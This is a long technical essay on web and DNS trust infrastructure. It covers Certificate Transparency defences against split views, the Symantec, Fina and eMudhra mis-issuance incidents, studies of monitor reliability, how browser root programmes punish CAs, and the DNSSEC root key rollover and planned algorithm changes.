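The operator might avoid exposure by showing the victim and the monitors different trees, which is called a split view. The victim's tree could have the false certificate as its sixth entry, while the monitors' tree had a harmless certificate in that position. Both trees would produce valid inclusion proofs, and each would be consistent with its own earlier versions. A split view is hard to maintain because no consistency proof can lead from one tree to the other, so the operator would have to recognise the victim and keep showing them the false tree for as long as they checked.

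### Several logs under separate operators

The first defence is to require promises from more than one operator. Chrome requires SCTs from two logs for a certificate lasting up to 180 days, and from three for a longer one. At least two of the logs must have different operators. The requirement for three logs will stop affecting new certificates in March 2027, when their maximum lifetime falls to 100 days.

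Apple has required signed certificate timestamps (SCTs) from two different log operators since April 2021, according to Hardenize, a company that tests websites' security settings. At the time, Chrome still required one SCT from a Google log, which made Google's logs a possible single point of failure. Chrome dropped that rule for certificates issued from 15 April 2022.

To hide a false certificate from monitors, an attacker now needs the help of a CA and two log operators, willing or not. If either operator runs its log honestly, the certificate becomes public. But Google runs both a CA and logs, so an attacker who controlled both would need only one other log operator.

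The attacker can also choose which two logs to use. If browsers accepted logs from eight independent operators, each with a 1% chance of being under the attacker's control, the chance that at least two were would be about one in 370. Adding operators would raise that chance, but it would also make it easier for CAs to find a working log when others fail.

Chrome requires at least one SCT from a log that is still in good standing when it checks the certificate. Others can come from logs that Google has retired, if their timestamps predate the retirement. Someone who stole the keys of two retired logs could backdate SCTs but would still need one from a log in good standing.

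Chrome stops enforcing CT if it has gone 70 days without an updated list of logs. This keeps an old browser from rejecting good certificates that use new logs. But an attacker who could block a victim's updates for that long could also switch the check off.

### Auditing the logs

Browser makers also test the logs. Apple requires a log to be available 99% of the time, which allows about three and a half days of downtime a year. The log must accept certificates from every root that Apple trusts, and it must never present conflicting trees. CAs must wait at least 74 days after Apple accepts a log before they can rely on its SCTs.

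Chrome has the same 99% target. In *How Chrome Monitors CT Logs*, Acer (2025) describes a program called Monologue that checks availability, looks for missing entries and compares trees over time. Google's engineers aim to respond to problems within 24 hours. In its *Certificate Transparency Log Policy*, Google also asks log operators to accept certificates from a Google test root so that it can submit its own entries and time how long they take to appear.

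A dishonest operator could treat the test certificates correctly and hide a single other certificate. To catch that, an auditor needs SCTs from real users' connections. But an SCT reveals which website someone visited, a privacy problem that *Efficient Gossip Protocols for Verifying the Consistency of Certificate Logs* (2015) raises. Chrome audits some of the SCTs that users encounter, and Acer lists these audits as one source of incident reports. Because they cover only a sample, they could easily miss an attack on one person.

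### Gossip and witnesses

A split view goes undetected only while people who see different trees do not compare them. Researchers have proposed gossip protocols in which browsers and web servers exchange the tree heads they have seen. Two signed heads from the same log with the same number of entries but different roots would be strong evidence of cheating, and anyone could verify them.

If the tree heads cover trees of different sizes, someone has to request a consistency proof from the log. If the log does not respond, its operator might be hiding a split view or the log might be broken, so the evidence is weaker.

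*Aggregation-Based Certificate Transparency Gossip* (2018) proposes having routers and similar equipment collect tree heads passing through the network. The log's operator would not know which routers were collecting them, and so would struggle to show the same false tree to everyone behind those routers. Users would benefit without running any new software.

Major browsers have not deployed either kind of gossip. *Think Global, Act Local* (2020) argues that communication among users' devices is hard to implement and does not scale, and proposes using independent witnesses instead. Each witness stores the latest head of a log. When the log produces a new one, the witness asks for a consistency proof and signs the new head only if the proof is valid. An honest witness therefore never signs two conflicting versions of a log.

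Requiring witness signatures can prevent a split view before anyone relies on it. Suppose browsers required signatures from any three of five witnesses. Any two groups of three would share at least one witness, and that witness would have to be dishonest to sign both trees. With ten witnesses and the same threshold, a log could show one tree to three witnesses and another to a different three, and all six could sign honestly. The threshold has to be more than half the number of witnesses to rule this out.

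Witness signatures are technically compatible with existing logs. *Keeping Authorities "Honest or Bust" with Decentralized Witness Cosigning* (2015) describes a working extension to Google's log software that attached a collective signature to each tree head. Old browsers could ignore the signature. A browser is protected only if it also receives the tree head and an inclusion proof, but today's browsers normally check just the SCT. Neither Chrome's certificate policy nor Apple's log programme requires witness signatures.

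### From databases to static files

An RFC 6962 log runs as a database and calculates an answer each time someone asks for entries or a proof. This takes a lot of computing resources when a log has hundreds of millions of entries and many monitors. A newer design publishes the tree as ordinary files called tiles, each containing up to 256 hashes. A full tile never changes, so any web server or cache can deliver copies of it.

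The person checking a certificate downloads the relevant tiles and computes the proof on their own computer. In a log with a billion entries, the path from certificate to root passes through about four tiles of 8 kilobytes each. Downloading tiles uses more data than downloading a 960-byte proof, but much less of the operator's computing power. It also improves privacy, because a request for a tile does not reveal which of its 256 entries the person wanted.

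These static logs also publish entries faster. Apple and Chrome allow them a merge delay of at most one minute, while Apple allows RFC 6962 logs 24 hours. A static log assigns a certificate its position in the tree before issuing the SCT, but McPherrin (2025), in *Chrome CT Policy changes to accept static-ct-api logs*, notes that an operator could still publish the entry afterwards. Sunlight, a program for running static logs, publishes the entry before issuing the SCT so that it cannot miss the deadline by accident, though an operator could change the software to miss it deliberately.

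Google began accepting applications from static logs on 1 April 2025. At first, Chrome still required every certificate to have an SCT from at least one RFC 6962 log. DeBlasio (2025) explains in *Discussion* that Chrome did so because the new software might have failed in several logs at once and some monitors could not yet read tiles. By November, Chrome had accepted static logs from three operators using two different programs, and many large monitors supported them. DeBlasio, writing for the Chrome team, therefore proposed dropping the requirement. By June 2026, Google's policy no longer included it.

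### Building the log into the certificate

CT was added to an existing certificate system, and it puts at least two more signatures, contained in signed certificate timestamps (SCTs), in each certificate. Elliptic-curve signatures add little data because they take about 64 bytes each. The smallest version of ML-DSA, the post-quantum standard, produces signatures of 2,420 bytes. With those, one CA signature and two SCTs would take up more than 7 kilobytes, which a browser would have to download whenever it connected to a new site.

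Merkle Tree Certificates avoid most of this by making the log part of issuance. *Merkle Tree Certificates* (Benjamin, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) is the draft specification, with contributors from Google, Apple and Cloudflare. A CA puts each new certificate into its own Merkle tree. The CA regularly signs the tree's root, which certifies every entry at once, according to Transparency.dev. Other organisations, called cosigners, can also sign the tree.

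Chrome then receives selected tree heads, called landmarks, in its background updates. A website sends its public key and an inclusion proof leading to one of these landmarks. The browser calculates the hashes and compares the result with the landmark it already has, so the certificate needs no signature. If the certificate is newer than the browser's latest landmark, the website must send a longer version that includes the signatures.

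Cloudflare announced a trial with Chrome in October 2025. Valenta reports in *MTC experiment early results* that it covered 1,000 domains and half the users of a test version of Chrome. Cloudflare created a landmark every hour, and browsers needed about 10 kilobytes to store them. The largest proof was 512 bytes, or 16 hashes, which is enough for a group of 65,536 certificates. Valenta expects proofs of 700 to 800 bytes if the whole web adopts the system, about a tenth the size of three ML-DSA signatures.

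The trial tested speed and reliability more than security. Every new certificate was backed by an ordinary one, and the signatures were still the older kind.

A CA cannot issue a working certificate and leave it out of the tree, because the browser requires proof that the certificate is included. Showing one victim a different tree, known as a split view, also becomes harder. Everyone using the same browser should receive the same landmarks, so the CA would have to interfere with the victim's browser updates. Users have to trust the browser maker to distribute the landmarks honestly, but they already trust it to supply the browser. For certificates newer than the latest landmark, protection depends on the cosigners.

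Apple's rules require three cosignatures and limit validity to seven days, according to Ivezic (2026) in *Apple MTC Policy Raises the Bar for Post-Quantum PKI*. This would give independent cosigners a role in browser security like the one researchers had proposed for witnesses. In *Chrome MTC Testing and Validation Trust Store*, Clements (2026) invited organisations that already ran trusted root CAs or CT logs to apply as test cosigners from July 2026.

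Cloudflare plans to issue the first public certificates of this kind in the first quarter of 2027, although its applications to four browser and operating-system makers were still pending in September (Zorz, 2026, *Post-quantum website certificates from Cloudflare are scheduled for early 2027*). Under Google's timetable, existing CT log operators will help to start the public system in the same quarter, and Chrome will open a separate list of trusted CAs for the new certificates in the third quarter (DigiCert, 2026). Google said in December that CAs were already testing whether their systems worked together and that most other major browsers had announced support.

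## What Certificate Transparency has caught and missed

Certificate Transparency caught its best-known early case in 2015, when Chrome required logging for only one type of certificate. Since then, its record has depended mostly on who searches the logs and what browser makers do about the results.

### Symantec's certificate for google.com

On 14 September 2015 Thawte, a CA owned by Symantec, issued a pre-certificate for google.com and www.google.com without Google's permission. *Improved Digital Certificate Security* (Somogyi and Eijdenberg, 2015) announced four days later that Google had found it in the public logs. The pre-certificate was for extended validation, in which the CA also checks the legal identity of the organisation behind a website. Chrome had required logging for these certificates since January.

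The pre-certificate came from an internal test, and Symantec dismissed several employees over it, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Symantec Sacks Staff After Issuing Unauthorized Google Certs*. Symantec then reported 23 unauthorised test certificates affecting five organisations, including Google and the browser maker Opera. Sleevi (2015) writes in *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* that Google found several more questionable certificates using only the logs and "a few minutes of work". An outsider could therefore show, without seeing Symantec's internal records, that the company's account was incomplete.

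The SSL Store's *Symantec & Google Working Together to Solve Mis-issuance Errors* describes how Google told Symantec to undergo new audits and to log every certificate it issued from 1 June 2016. In 2017, after further failures came to light, Google and Mozilla decided to phase out Symantec's roots, and Symantec sold its certificate business to DigiCert. In April 2018, Chrome stopped accepting Symantec certificates issued before June 2016, and that October it stopped accepting almost all the rest. The logs had exposed the first false certificate within days, but Chrome continued to accept certificates from Symantec's roots for three more years.

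### Twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1

Google had helped design CT and was watching for certificates issued for its own names. Cloudflare, which runs CT logs and sells a service that warns customers about unexpected certificates, missed a series of false certificates for one of its own addresses.

The IP address 1.1.1.1 belongs to Cloudflare's public DNS resolver. A device that encrypts its lookups connects to the resolver by address, because it cannot look up a name until it has a resolver. The resolver's certificate therefore has to contain the address. Someone with a false certificate for 1.1.1.1 who could also intercept the connection could read a user's lookups and send back false answers.

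Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) lists twelve such certificates, which the Croatian CA Fina issued between 18 February 2024 and 26 August 2025. Fina revoked five within 33 minutes, and the other seven remained valid for 9 to 102 days. All twelve were in the public logs, but the first public report that Cloudflare lists appeared on the forum Hacker News on 1 September 2025, more than 18 months after Fina issued the first certificate.

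Cloudflare gives three reasons why it missed them:

- Its alert system did not cover certificates for IP addresses.
- It had so many legitimate certificates that staff could not review every alert by hand, and it had not built adequate filters.
- Because the alerts were so noisy, it had not switched them on for all its domains.

Outsiders also reported the problem through Cloudflare's vulnerability programme on 2 and 3 September, but staff misjudged both reports. The right team noticed a message on a public mailing list at 10:59 UTC on 3 September. *Incident Report* (Zhang, 2025), published the same day, gave the details of three certificates that were still valid. Microsoft was blocking the certificates by that evening, and Fina revoked the last one at 06:33 the next morning, less than 20 hours after the right team noticed the message.

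Cloudflare found no evidence that anyone had used the certificates in an attack. Chrome, Android, Apple and Mozilla did not trust Fina by default, but Microsoft did. Fina said it had destroyed the private keys, but Cloudflare could not verify this. Cloudflare also called the detection lucky, because most DNS software does not require proof that a certificate is in a log. That software would have accepted the certificates even if Fina had not logged them.

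Perincic gives Fina's explanation in *Financijska agencija (Fina): Mis-issued certificates*. Employees had entered the wrong address while testing the live system, under a procedure Fina had allowed since 2019. They had also issued a certificate for 2.2.2.2, which belongs to Oracle, bringing the total to 13. Fina's internal checks sampled customers' certificates but left out test certificates, and it had no working software to detect badly formed certificates before issuing them.

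A participant in the discussion that Zhang started searched a certificate database and quickly found other Fina certificates with private network addresses, spaces in domain names and names that cannot exist on the public internet. Fina later disclosed that it had left 33 valid certificates, of a type used in payment services, out of the public logs. A new auditor examined the company, which reported in February 2026 that it had completed all its planned corrections.

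### Eight keys that anyone could calculate

In October 2026, a researcher known as Wayne showed that the private keys of eight issuing certificates from the Indian CA eMudhra were tiny numbers. *eMudhra Intermediate CA Compromise* (Tsai, 2026) reproduces a report listing them as 4, 56, 66, 115, 155, 156, 230 and 237. A key of this type should be a random number of up to about 116 digits. Anyone with a computer could find eMudhra's keys in a fraction of a second by calculating the public key for 1, 2, 3 and so on until one matched the certificate.

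The weakness had existed since April 2025. According to *eMudhra Intermediate CA Compromise* (2026), a website explaining the incident, the logs contained no certificates issued with these keys. Browsers that enforce CT would have rejected an unlogged certificate, so the absence of logged certificates was good evidence that nobody had used the keys against those browsers' users. It gave no such assurance for users of software that does not check for logging.

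Wayne reported the keys on 17 October. Firefox and Chrome blocked the certificates that day, Apple on 19 October and Microsoft on 20 October. Apple's *About the compromised eMudhra intermediate CAs* (2026) warned that command-line tools on its computers, such as curl and git, might still accept them. Filippo Valsorda, a cryptography engineer whom Tsai quotes, expected the clean-up to take a very long time because so many forgotten machines and programs have their own lists of trusted roots.

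eMudhra announced that it was leaving the public web-certificate business. It had still not filed a formal incident report by 1 November, according to *Aftermath of the eMudhra weak private keys, and macOS command-line tools* (2026).

### How many certificates do monitors miss?

Most domain owners cannot search the logs themselves. In *Certificate Transparency in the Wild*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2019) calculated that even the smallest adequate set of logs grew by about 5 million records, or 28 gigabytes, a day. Owners therefore rely on third-party monitors. The researchers tested five of these with 6,000 domains.

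Nobody had a complete list of the certificates for each domain, so the researchers combined the results of all five monitors and counted how many certificates each had missed. The combined list for the 1,000 most popular websites had 382,051 certificates, and every monitor missed at least an eighth of them. The monitors did much better on less popular sites. Censys, for example, missed only 0.1% of the certificates for sites ranked between 100,000 and 500,000.

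In *Certificate Transparency Revisited* (2024), Sun, Lin and colleagues repeated the comparison with six monitors and about 4,000 domains. They searched every day for 52 days in early 2020 and collected 964,050 different certificates. The table combines the two studies, with percentages for 2020 calculated from the published counts.

| Monitor | Missed for top 1,000 sites, 2018 | Missed at least once, 2020 | Never returned, 2020 | Days to find at least 99% of delayed certificates, 2020 |
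|---|---|---|---|---|
| Censys | 12.6% | 21.4% | 0.3% | 15 |
| crt.sh | 14.4% | 8.4% | 0% | 6 |
| Facebook | 34.0% | 65.7% | 39.9% | 4 |
| SSLMate | 47.1% | 32.2% | 0% | 2 |
| Google | 52.3% | 9.9% | 2.1% | 2 |
| Entrust | Not tested | 64.5% | 53.7% | 34 |

The high figures in the third column include certificates that an owner could still find. Every miss by crt.sh was a delay, and most of SSLMate's came from server errors that it reported to the user. Most of Entrust's missing certificates were due to its limit of 5,000 results per search.

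Some flaws could have helped an attacker. Browsers ignore capitalization in domain names, but Entrust's search did not. An attacker could have obtained a certificate for "WwW.fAceBOoK.cOm", and someone searching Entrust for "www.facebook.com" would not have seen it.

Andrew Ayer, who founded SSLMate, disputed the earlier study in *Reliability of Monitors*, a discussion started by Kimura (2023). Ayer said the researchers had read only the first page of long results and had counted some certificates that browsers would not accept. When he asked for an example of a properly logged certificate that SSLMate had missed, they could not provide one. Ayer was defending his own product, but the later study supports him on this point, because it found no certificate that SSLMate never returned. The 47.1% figure for SSLMate is therefore probably far too high.

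Monitors may also have become faster. *Postcertificates for Revocation Transparency* reports that in 2022 Censys usually found certificates soon after a log published them. Even for the slowest logs, the typical delay was within the time a log is allowed for publishing an entry. These delays were measured only for certificates that Censys found, not for any it missed.

An owner who receives no alert still cannot tell whether there was nothing to report or the monitor failed. *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants* (2026) proposes receipts that would let an owner prove that a monitor had overlooked a certificate. The owner could then test a monitor at random or use several to check one another. Better monitors would not have solved Cloudflare's main problem, which was that it already received more alerts than its staff could read.

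### How browser makers punish CAs

The companies that run root programmes have most of the power to punish a CA, and logs have none. These companies set rules for CAs and decide which ones a browser or operating system trusts. Removing a root at once, as browser makers did with DigiNotar's, breaks every website that depends on it. Chrome now often sets a cut-off date instead, and continues to accept certificates that a log timestamped before that date while rejecting later ones. A CA could backdate a certificate, but it would need a log operator's help to falsify the log's timestamp.

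According to Cloudflare, Chrome and Mozilla both planned to reject certificates issued after November 2024 by Entrust, one of the older commercial CAs, because of concerns about its compliance. *Upcoming change for Entrust CAs included in the Chrome Root Store* (Dickson, 2024) announced Chrome's decision in June of that year. Entrust arranged to supply its customers with certificates from another CA, SSL.com.

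In May 2025, the Chrome Root Program's *Upcoming change for CA certificates included in the Chrome Root Store* cited "patterns of concerning behavior" over the previous year by two CAs, Chunghwa Telecom of Taiwan and Netlock of Hungary. Chrome would reject their certificates if the earliest log timestamp was after 31 July.

The Spanish CA Firmaprofesional lost Chrome's trust in 2026, though the case involved no false website certificate. Chrome had barred roots used for websites from also supporting other services, such as electronic signatures. *Firmaprofesional* (2026), written by clopez for the company, identifies seven issuing certificates that broke this rule, none of which had ever issued a website certificate. Firmaprofesional had twice told Google that it intended to comply but had not answered three earlier requests for comments or a progress report. It accepted a cut-off date of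 30 September and moved its website certificates to DigiCert.

Some root removals are routine. Under Mozilla's *CA/Root CA Lifecycles*, Firefox stops trusting a root for websites once its key is more than 15 years old, regardless of the CA's record.

### Who oversees the browser makers?

These decisions give a few companies power over which CAs can stay in business. Google makes the rules for Chrome and judges whether CAs have followed them, while running a CA of its own. The rules cover small details. In August 2026, Let's Encrypt's *2026.08.10 CPS missing root program attestation* (2026) announced that the CA had filed an incident report for missing a deadline to add a compliance statement to one of its documents.

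Critics also question whether the companies treat all CAs equally. Microsoft, which runs both a CA and a root programme, reported that it had not revoked a group of faulty certificates within the required five days. A commenter pointed out that Entrust's removal had begun with a similar event and asked whether Microsoft expected to remain trusted. A large CA has another advantage, because a browser that rejected its certificates would stop working with many popular websites.

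Google replies that a CA's value to Chrome's users must exceed the risk of trusting it. The Chrome Root Program says it expects CAs that make mistakes to show evidence of improvement, and it lets companies override its decision on their own computers. *Déjà Vu in the WebPKI*, a post on the blog Unmitigated Risk, also defends the 2025 removals and blames CAs for repeatedly failing to learn the same lesson.

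This power has some limits. Root programmes make separate decisions, which is why Windows trusted Fina when Firefox did not. Much of the argument also takes place in public, where CAs can correct mistakes. Firmaprofesional, for example, said that Google had misdescribed two of the seven certificates, and Google agreed. But a CA that loses the argument cannot appeal to any independent body except a court.

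Governments could require browsers to trust particular CAs, but that would weaken the main penalty for mis-issuance. A commenter on Perincic's report noted that Fina is the kind of government-mandated CA that the European Union had wanted browsers to accept. Independent review of removals would address the concern about fairness without forcing browsers to keep a CA they consider unsafe. In urgent cases, the review would have to come after the removal, since even a few days' delay could expose users to attack.

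### Harm that logs cannot prevent or reveal

CT gives no protection between a false certificate's first use and its discovery, and an attacker may need only an hour to steal passwords. Even after a CA revokes the certificate, some software still accepts it because it never receives the revocation information.

Software that does not enforce CT remains exposed even when browsers are safe, as the Fina and eMudhra cases showed. This gap may shrink because Microsoft (2025) began including a list of trusted logs in regular Windows updates in June 2025, which gives Windows a way to check certificates against those logs. Old devices and programs with their own root lists would not benefit.

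A log entry also does not show why a CA issued a certificate. A government could order a CA to issue one, or order a hosting company to pass the CA's automatic check on a customer's domain. The entry would look normal either way. The domain's owner might notice an unexpected certificate, but would struggle to tell it from a legitimate renewal if several departments or suppliers requested certificates for the same domain. If someone instead copied the private key for the owner's existing certificate, no new certificate would appear in the logs.

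A domain owner who never checks the logs gets little direct benefit from CT. A stranger may notice an unauthorized certificate for a famous address such as 1.1.1.1, but is unlikely to know whether a local clinic ordered the latest certificate for its website. Shorter certificate lifetimes will make monitoring harder, because each site will produce more entries to check.

Logging also reduces privacy, because anyone can read the names in logged certificates. Fina's included the internal name "spoint2013" and private IP addresses such as 10.1.134.20. An attacker can use such details to map an organisation's network, and a name like "merger.example.com" could reveal a business plan.

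Some CAs tried replacing the sensitive part of a domain name with a question mark in the logs. Sun and colleagues found only two such certificates, and Facebook's and Google's monitors failed to index either correctly. A domain owner can instead use a wildcard certificate for *.example.com, which covers every name directly under example.com without listing any of them. But if several servers share that certificate's private key, a thief who takes it from one server can impersonate them all.

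## Replacing a root key

When a certificate authority fails, browser makers can remove its root in a software update and keep trusting the others. The DNS uses only one root key at a time, so resolvers have to accept a new key before they stop trusting the old one.

### Why replacement is harder than custody

The private half of the root's key signing key (KSK) exists only in HSMs and backups at two guarded sites. PortSwigger's *Important insights gleaned from first-ever root key roll, says ICANN* reports that the public half is on millions of systems. PTI, ICANN's affiliate, can create a new key pair in an afternoon, but it has no list of the systems that need the public half and cannot update them.

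Other DNS zones can replace their keys more easily. If the operator of "example" wants a new KSK, the root can publish a signed hash of it, which resolvers use to verify the new key. No zone above the root can do this for the root's own key. In *Rolling the root key* (2026), Geoff Huston, who measures DNS use for APNIC, the Asia-Pacific address registry, gives this as the reason root keys last so long. He notes that the first two were each used for about eight years, while most DNSSEC keys last from several months to two years.

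A resolver can get the new key in three ways. An administrator can install it from a signed file on IANA's website, a software supplier can include it in an update, or the resolver can obtain it from the DNS using the procedure defined in RFC 5011.

### The 30-day method

Under RFC 5011, the old key introduces the new one:

1. **Publication.** PTI adds the new KSK to the root's list of keys and signs the list with the current KSK.
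2. **Observation.** A resolver downloads the list at regular intervals. It checks the signature with the key it already trusts, finds an unfamiliar KSK and starts a timer.
3. **Waiting.** The timer runs for 30 days, or for the cache lifetime of the first list that contained the new key, if that is longer. If a validly signed list arrives without the new key, the resolver starts again.
4. **Acceptance.** Once the time is up, the resolver needs to see the new key in one more valid list. It then stores the key as a trust anchor, alongside the old one.
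5. **Switch.** PTI starts signing the list with the new KSK.
6. **Revocation.** PTI publishes the old KSK with a marker called the revoke bit, and the old KSK signs its own revocation. Resolvers that see this stop trusting it for good.

The method works only if the resolver is running at the right time and can save the new key. Wessels and Arends advise administrators to check that the resolver has permission to write to the folder where it stores its keys. A router that sat in a warehouse throughout the changeover, with only the old key in its firmware, cannot accept the new key this way because the old key no longer signs the list.

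### When a thief already has the old key

RFC 5011 assumes that only the rightful owner can sign with the old key. A thief who has copied that key and also controls a victim's network connection can forge DNS answers at once, and can put a key of their own on a forged list. If the victim's resolver receives only forged lists for 30 days, it will adopt the thief's key and keep it even after PTI revokes the stolen one.

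A single genuine list during those 30 days would restart the timer, because it would not include the thief's key. The wait therefore protects most resolvers from adopting a false key, since few attackers can control a connection for a month, but it doesn't stop the thief from forging answers in the meantime.

The wait also delays PTI's recovery. If PTI introduced a new key only after discovering the theft, resolvers would keep accepting the thief's signatures for at least another 30 days, because revoking the stolen key sooner would leave them with no root key.

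The solution is to distribute a spare key in advance. When IANA announced the latest root key in 2024, James Mitchell, its director of technical services, wrote that publishing the key nearly two years early would also allow a quicker switch in an emergency. Resolvers that already trust a second key can switch to it as soon as PTI does. A victim whose connection the thief controls would still be at risk, because the thief could block the revocation from reaching the resolver.

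There is not always a spare key. The old key, KSK-2017, can serve as one until PTI revokes it on 11 January 2027. PTI does not plan to create the next key until 30 April, and that key must then appear in the root zone for 30 days before resolvers will accept it. If KSK-2024 were stolen or lost after the revocation and before resolvers accept the new key, administrators and software suppliers would have to install a replacement themselves.

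### From KSK-2017 to KSK-2024

The current root key change is the second since ICANN began signing the root in 2010. The dates come from IANA's *Trust Anchors and Rollovers* and ceremony schedule, and from Huston's account.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| July 2024 | IANA puts the public half of KSK-2024 on its website |
| 11 January 2025 | KSK-2024 appears in the root zone |
| 10 February 2025 | Resolvers that follow RFC 5011 can begin to trust it |
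| 11 October 2026 | KSK-2024 takes over signing from KSK-2017 |
| 11 January 2027 | Planned revocation of KSK-2017 |
| 22 March 2027 | Planned removal of KSK-2017 from the root zone |
| 29 April 2027 | Planned ceremony to delete the private half of KSK-2017 |

The new key was in the root zone for 21 months before PTI relied on it, although RFC 5011 requires only one month. The long wait gave people time to find and fix resolvers where the automatic method had failed.

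Finding resolvers that lack the new key is difficult. Some resolvers report which root keys they trust by sending the root servers a query for a special name. The name "_ta-4f66-9728", for example, stands for KSK-2017 and KSK-2024. Before the first change, planned for October 2017, these reports were confusing. Some listed keys that the root had never used, and some addresses alternated between two different reports, perhaps because several resolvers shared an address. ICANN postponed the change for a year and used the time to contact software developers who had not added the new key and operators whose resolvers seemed to lack it.

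By July 2026, more than 95% of the reporting resolvers trusted KSK-2024. About 3.5% also still listed the original key from 2010, which PTI had revoked in 2019. Revocation evidently does not reach every machine, so PTI has good reason to destroy the private key as well as revoke the public one.

These percentages are shares of resolvers, not users, and a resolver may serve anything from a single laptop to several million customers. LACNIC likewise notes that a few outdated resolvers inside large networks can cut off many users.

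Huston tried to count users instead by placing tests in online advertisements. The user's browser tries to fetch an image from an address beginning "root-key-sentinel-is-ta-38696", where 38696 is the number of KSK-2024. A resolver that supports the test answers normally if it trusts that key and returns an error if it does not. In April 2026 the test showed clear trust in KSK-2024 for only 17% of users behind resolvers that check DNSSEC. After Huston added the reverse query, the figure fell to 12%, and another 7% appeared to be behind resolvers that did not trust the key.

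Since about 35% of internet users were behind such resolvers, that 7% would have been about 2.5% of all users, or well over 100 million people. But the test is unreliable. When a resolver returns an error, the user's device often queries another, and the two answers get mixed up. Huston himself concluded that "We just don't know" how many resolvers had learned the key.

ICANN's *Preparing for the Root Zone KSK Rollover* (2026) warned that any checking resolver without the new key would cut its users off from the internet. PTI made the switch on 11 October, and ICANN announced four days later that it had gone as planned. JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from the Japanese domain registry, adds that ICANN was looking into reports that the change had affected some systems.

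Only small failures became public in the first two days. Domain Brief's *Der Schlüsselwechsel der Root-Zone ist ohne größere bekannte Störungen angelaufen* describes an administrator whose mail servers, running Ubuntu 22.04 or older, had stopped resolving signed domains, and an owner of an ASUS router whose firmware contained only the old key. Some failures may have come later, because resolvers can keep an old list of keys for up to two days. Even so, nobody reported a disruption on the scale that Huston's 7% implied, so most of those users probably had a working resolver.

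### When the mathematics fails

A spare key helps if somebody steals the current one, but not if somebody finds a way to calculate RSA private keys from public ones, because KSK-2017 and KSK-2024 both use RSA.

For example, such an attacker could forge a signature for a tiny RSA key whose public key is the pair of numbers 33 and 3. Anyone can factor 33 into 3 × 11. Subtracting one from each factor and multiplying gives 2 × 10 = 20. The private key is 7, because 7 × 3 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 20. To sign a document whose hash is 4, the attacker calculates 4<sup>7</sup> modulo 33, which is 16. Anyone who checks the signature finds that 16<sup>3</sup> modulo 33 is 4, which matches the hash, so the signature is valid.

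The real root key uses a 617-digit number in place of 33, and nobody is known to be able to factor it. The key's safety depends on that difficulty. An attacker who could factor the number would need only the file on IANA's website and could forge signatures without going near a safe, a smartcard or a witness. The ceremony records would show nothing wrong, so the first evidence of the attack would be a forged signature.

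This danger became less remote in December 2026. On 2 December the US National Security Agency urged the country's most sensitive networks to move faster to post-quantum cryptography. Three days later, the AI companies Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI explained in a joint statement that the notice referred to their discoveries. While testing unreleased models, each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet.

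According to the statement, the weaknesses are in "the underlying mathematics", so they have always existed. They do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, and the companies do not consider them an immediate threat to the public. Both companies nevertheless moved up the replacement of their own systems' cryptography from several years away to the first half of 2027. They are withholding their methods and have not named an algorithm.

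Someone responsible for a root key therefore cannot tell from the statement whether that key is affected. According to a Financial Times report, summarised by Bloomingbit in December 2026, the research does not break 2,048-bit RSA, the kind of key that PTI uses for the present DNS root. There is less reassurance about P-256, the elliptic curve to which ICANN planned to move the root. Google has decided to stop accepting P-256 in CA keys, although nobody has published a method of breaking it.

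### The plan to move the root to ECDSA

In February 2026 ICANN proposed replacing RSA with ECDSA, an elliptic-curve signature algorithm, using the P-256 curve. ECDSA signatures are much shorter, most DNS software already supports them, and many top-level domains use them. A 2021 review had also criticised ICANN for having no plan to change the root's algorithm. In October 2026 Domain Brief reported that ICANN intended to carry out the proposal unchanged.

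The plan takes four years:

- In 2027 PTI creates the ECDSA key and copies it to both sites.
- For at least one quarter, the root publishes ECDSA signatures without the keys needed to check them. This lets old, unsigned copies disappear from caches, so that no resolver learns of the new algorithm and then finds a signature missing.
- The root publishes the ECDSA keys and signs everything with both algorithms for almost two years, while resolvers learn to trust the new KSK.
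- PTI revokes the RSA key and, 70 days later, removes all RSA keys and signatures from the root.
- By 2030, PTI has destroyed the private RSA key at both sites.

As in the current change, PTI would sign spare versions in case it had to wait or go back a step. Once it had revoked the RSA key, it could only go forward.

During the period with signatures from two algorithms, almost every signed answer grows, whereas an ordinary KSK change lengthens only the list of keys, which fewer than 0.5% of queries to the root ask for. Many DNS programs limit a reply sent as a single packet, the usual method, to 1,232 bytes. If the reply is longer, the resolver has to ask again over TCP, which is slower and requires a connection first.

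ICANN would therefore shorten the RSA zone signing key (ZSK) from 2,048 to 1,536 bits. An RSA signature is as long as its key, so each signature would shrink from 256 bytes to 192. Adding a 64-byte ECDSA signature would bring the total back to 256 bytes.

Shorter keys are also easier to break, and researchers already have a practical way to forge signatures for 1,024-bit RSA. Replacing the ZSK every quarter limits what an attacker could gain, but ICANN would reduce its safety margin while attacks on RSA are improving.

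An attacker would normally need to forge only one of the two signatures, because resolvers accept a record if either is valid. This rule keeps resolvers that support only one algorithm working, but it also means that the root would be only as strong as the weaker algorithm for nearly two years.

Changing algorithms would be valuable practice whichever one ICANN chose. The choice of P-256 is harder to defend than it was in February. ICANN has not yet created the key, so choosing another algorithm now would be far easier than abandoning P-256 after millions of resolvers had started to trust the key.

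### Post-quantum signatures and the size of a DNS reply

ECDSA would not protect the root from quantum computers. An ECDSA private key is a number, and the public key is the result of adding a fixed point on an elliptic curve to itself that many times. A powerful enough quantum computer could compute the private key from the public key, just as it could factor an RSA key. ICANN's proposal does not discuss post-quantum algorithms.

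DNSSEC has more time than encryption to move to post-quantum algorithms. Someone who records an encrypted message today may be able to read it in 20 years, but a forged DNS signature is useful only while resolvers trust the key. Huston argues that most DNSSEC keys therefore do not need post-quantum algorithms yet, but that the root's KSK is the exception. If a P-256 key became the only root key in 2029 and lasted about eight years, as the first two root keys did, it would stay in use until about 2037.

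The obstacle is again the size of replies. Even the smallest ML-DSA signature is almost twice the 1,232-byte limit. When someone asks the root for a name that does not exist, the reply can contain three signatures:

| Algorithm | One signature | Three signatures |
|---|---|---|
| ECDSA P-256 | 64 bytes | 192 bytes |
| RSA, 2,048-bit | 256 bytes | 768 bytes |
| ML-DSA, smallest version | 2,420 bytes | 7,260 bytes |

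With ML-DSA, nearly every resolver that requested signatures would have to repeat its query over TCP, and the root servers would have to handle those connections. Merkle Tree Certificates avoid most of this overhead on the web, but they rely on frequent browser updates, and many resolvers have not been updated in years.

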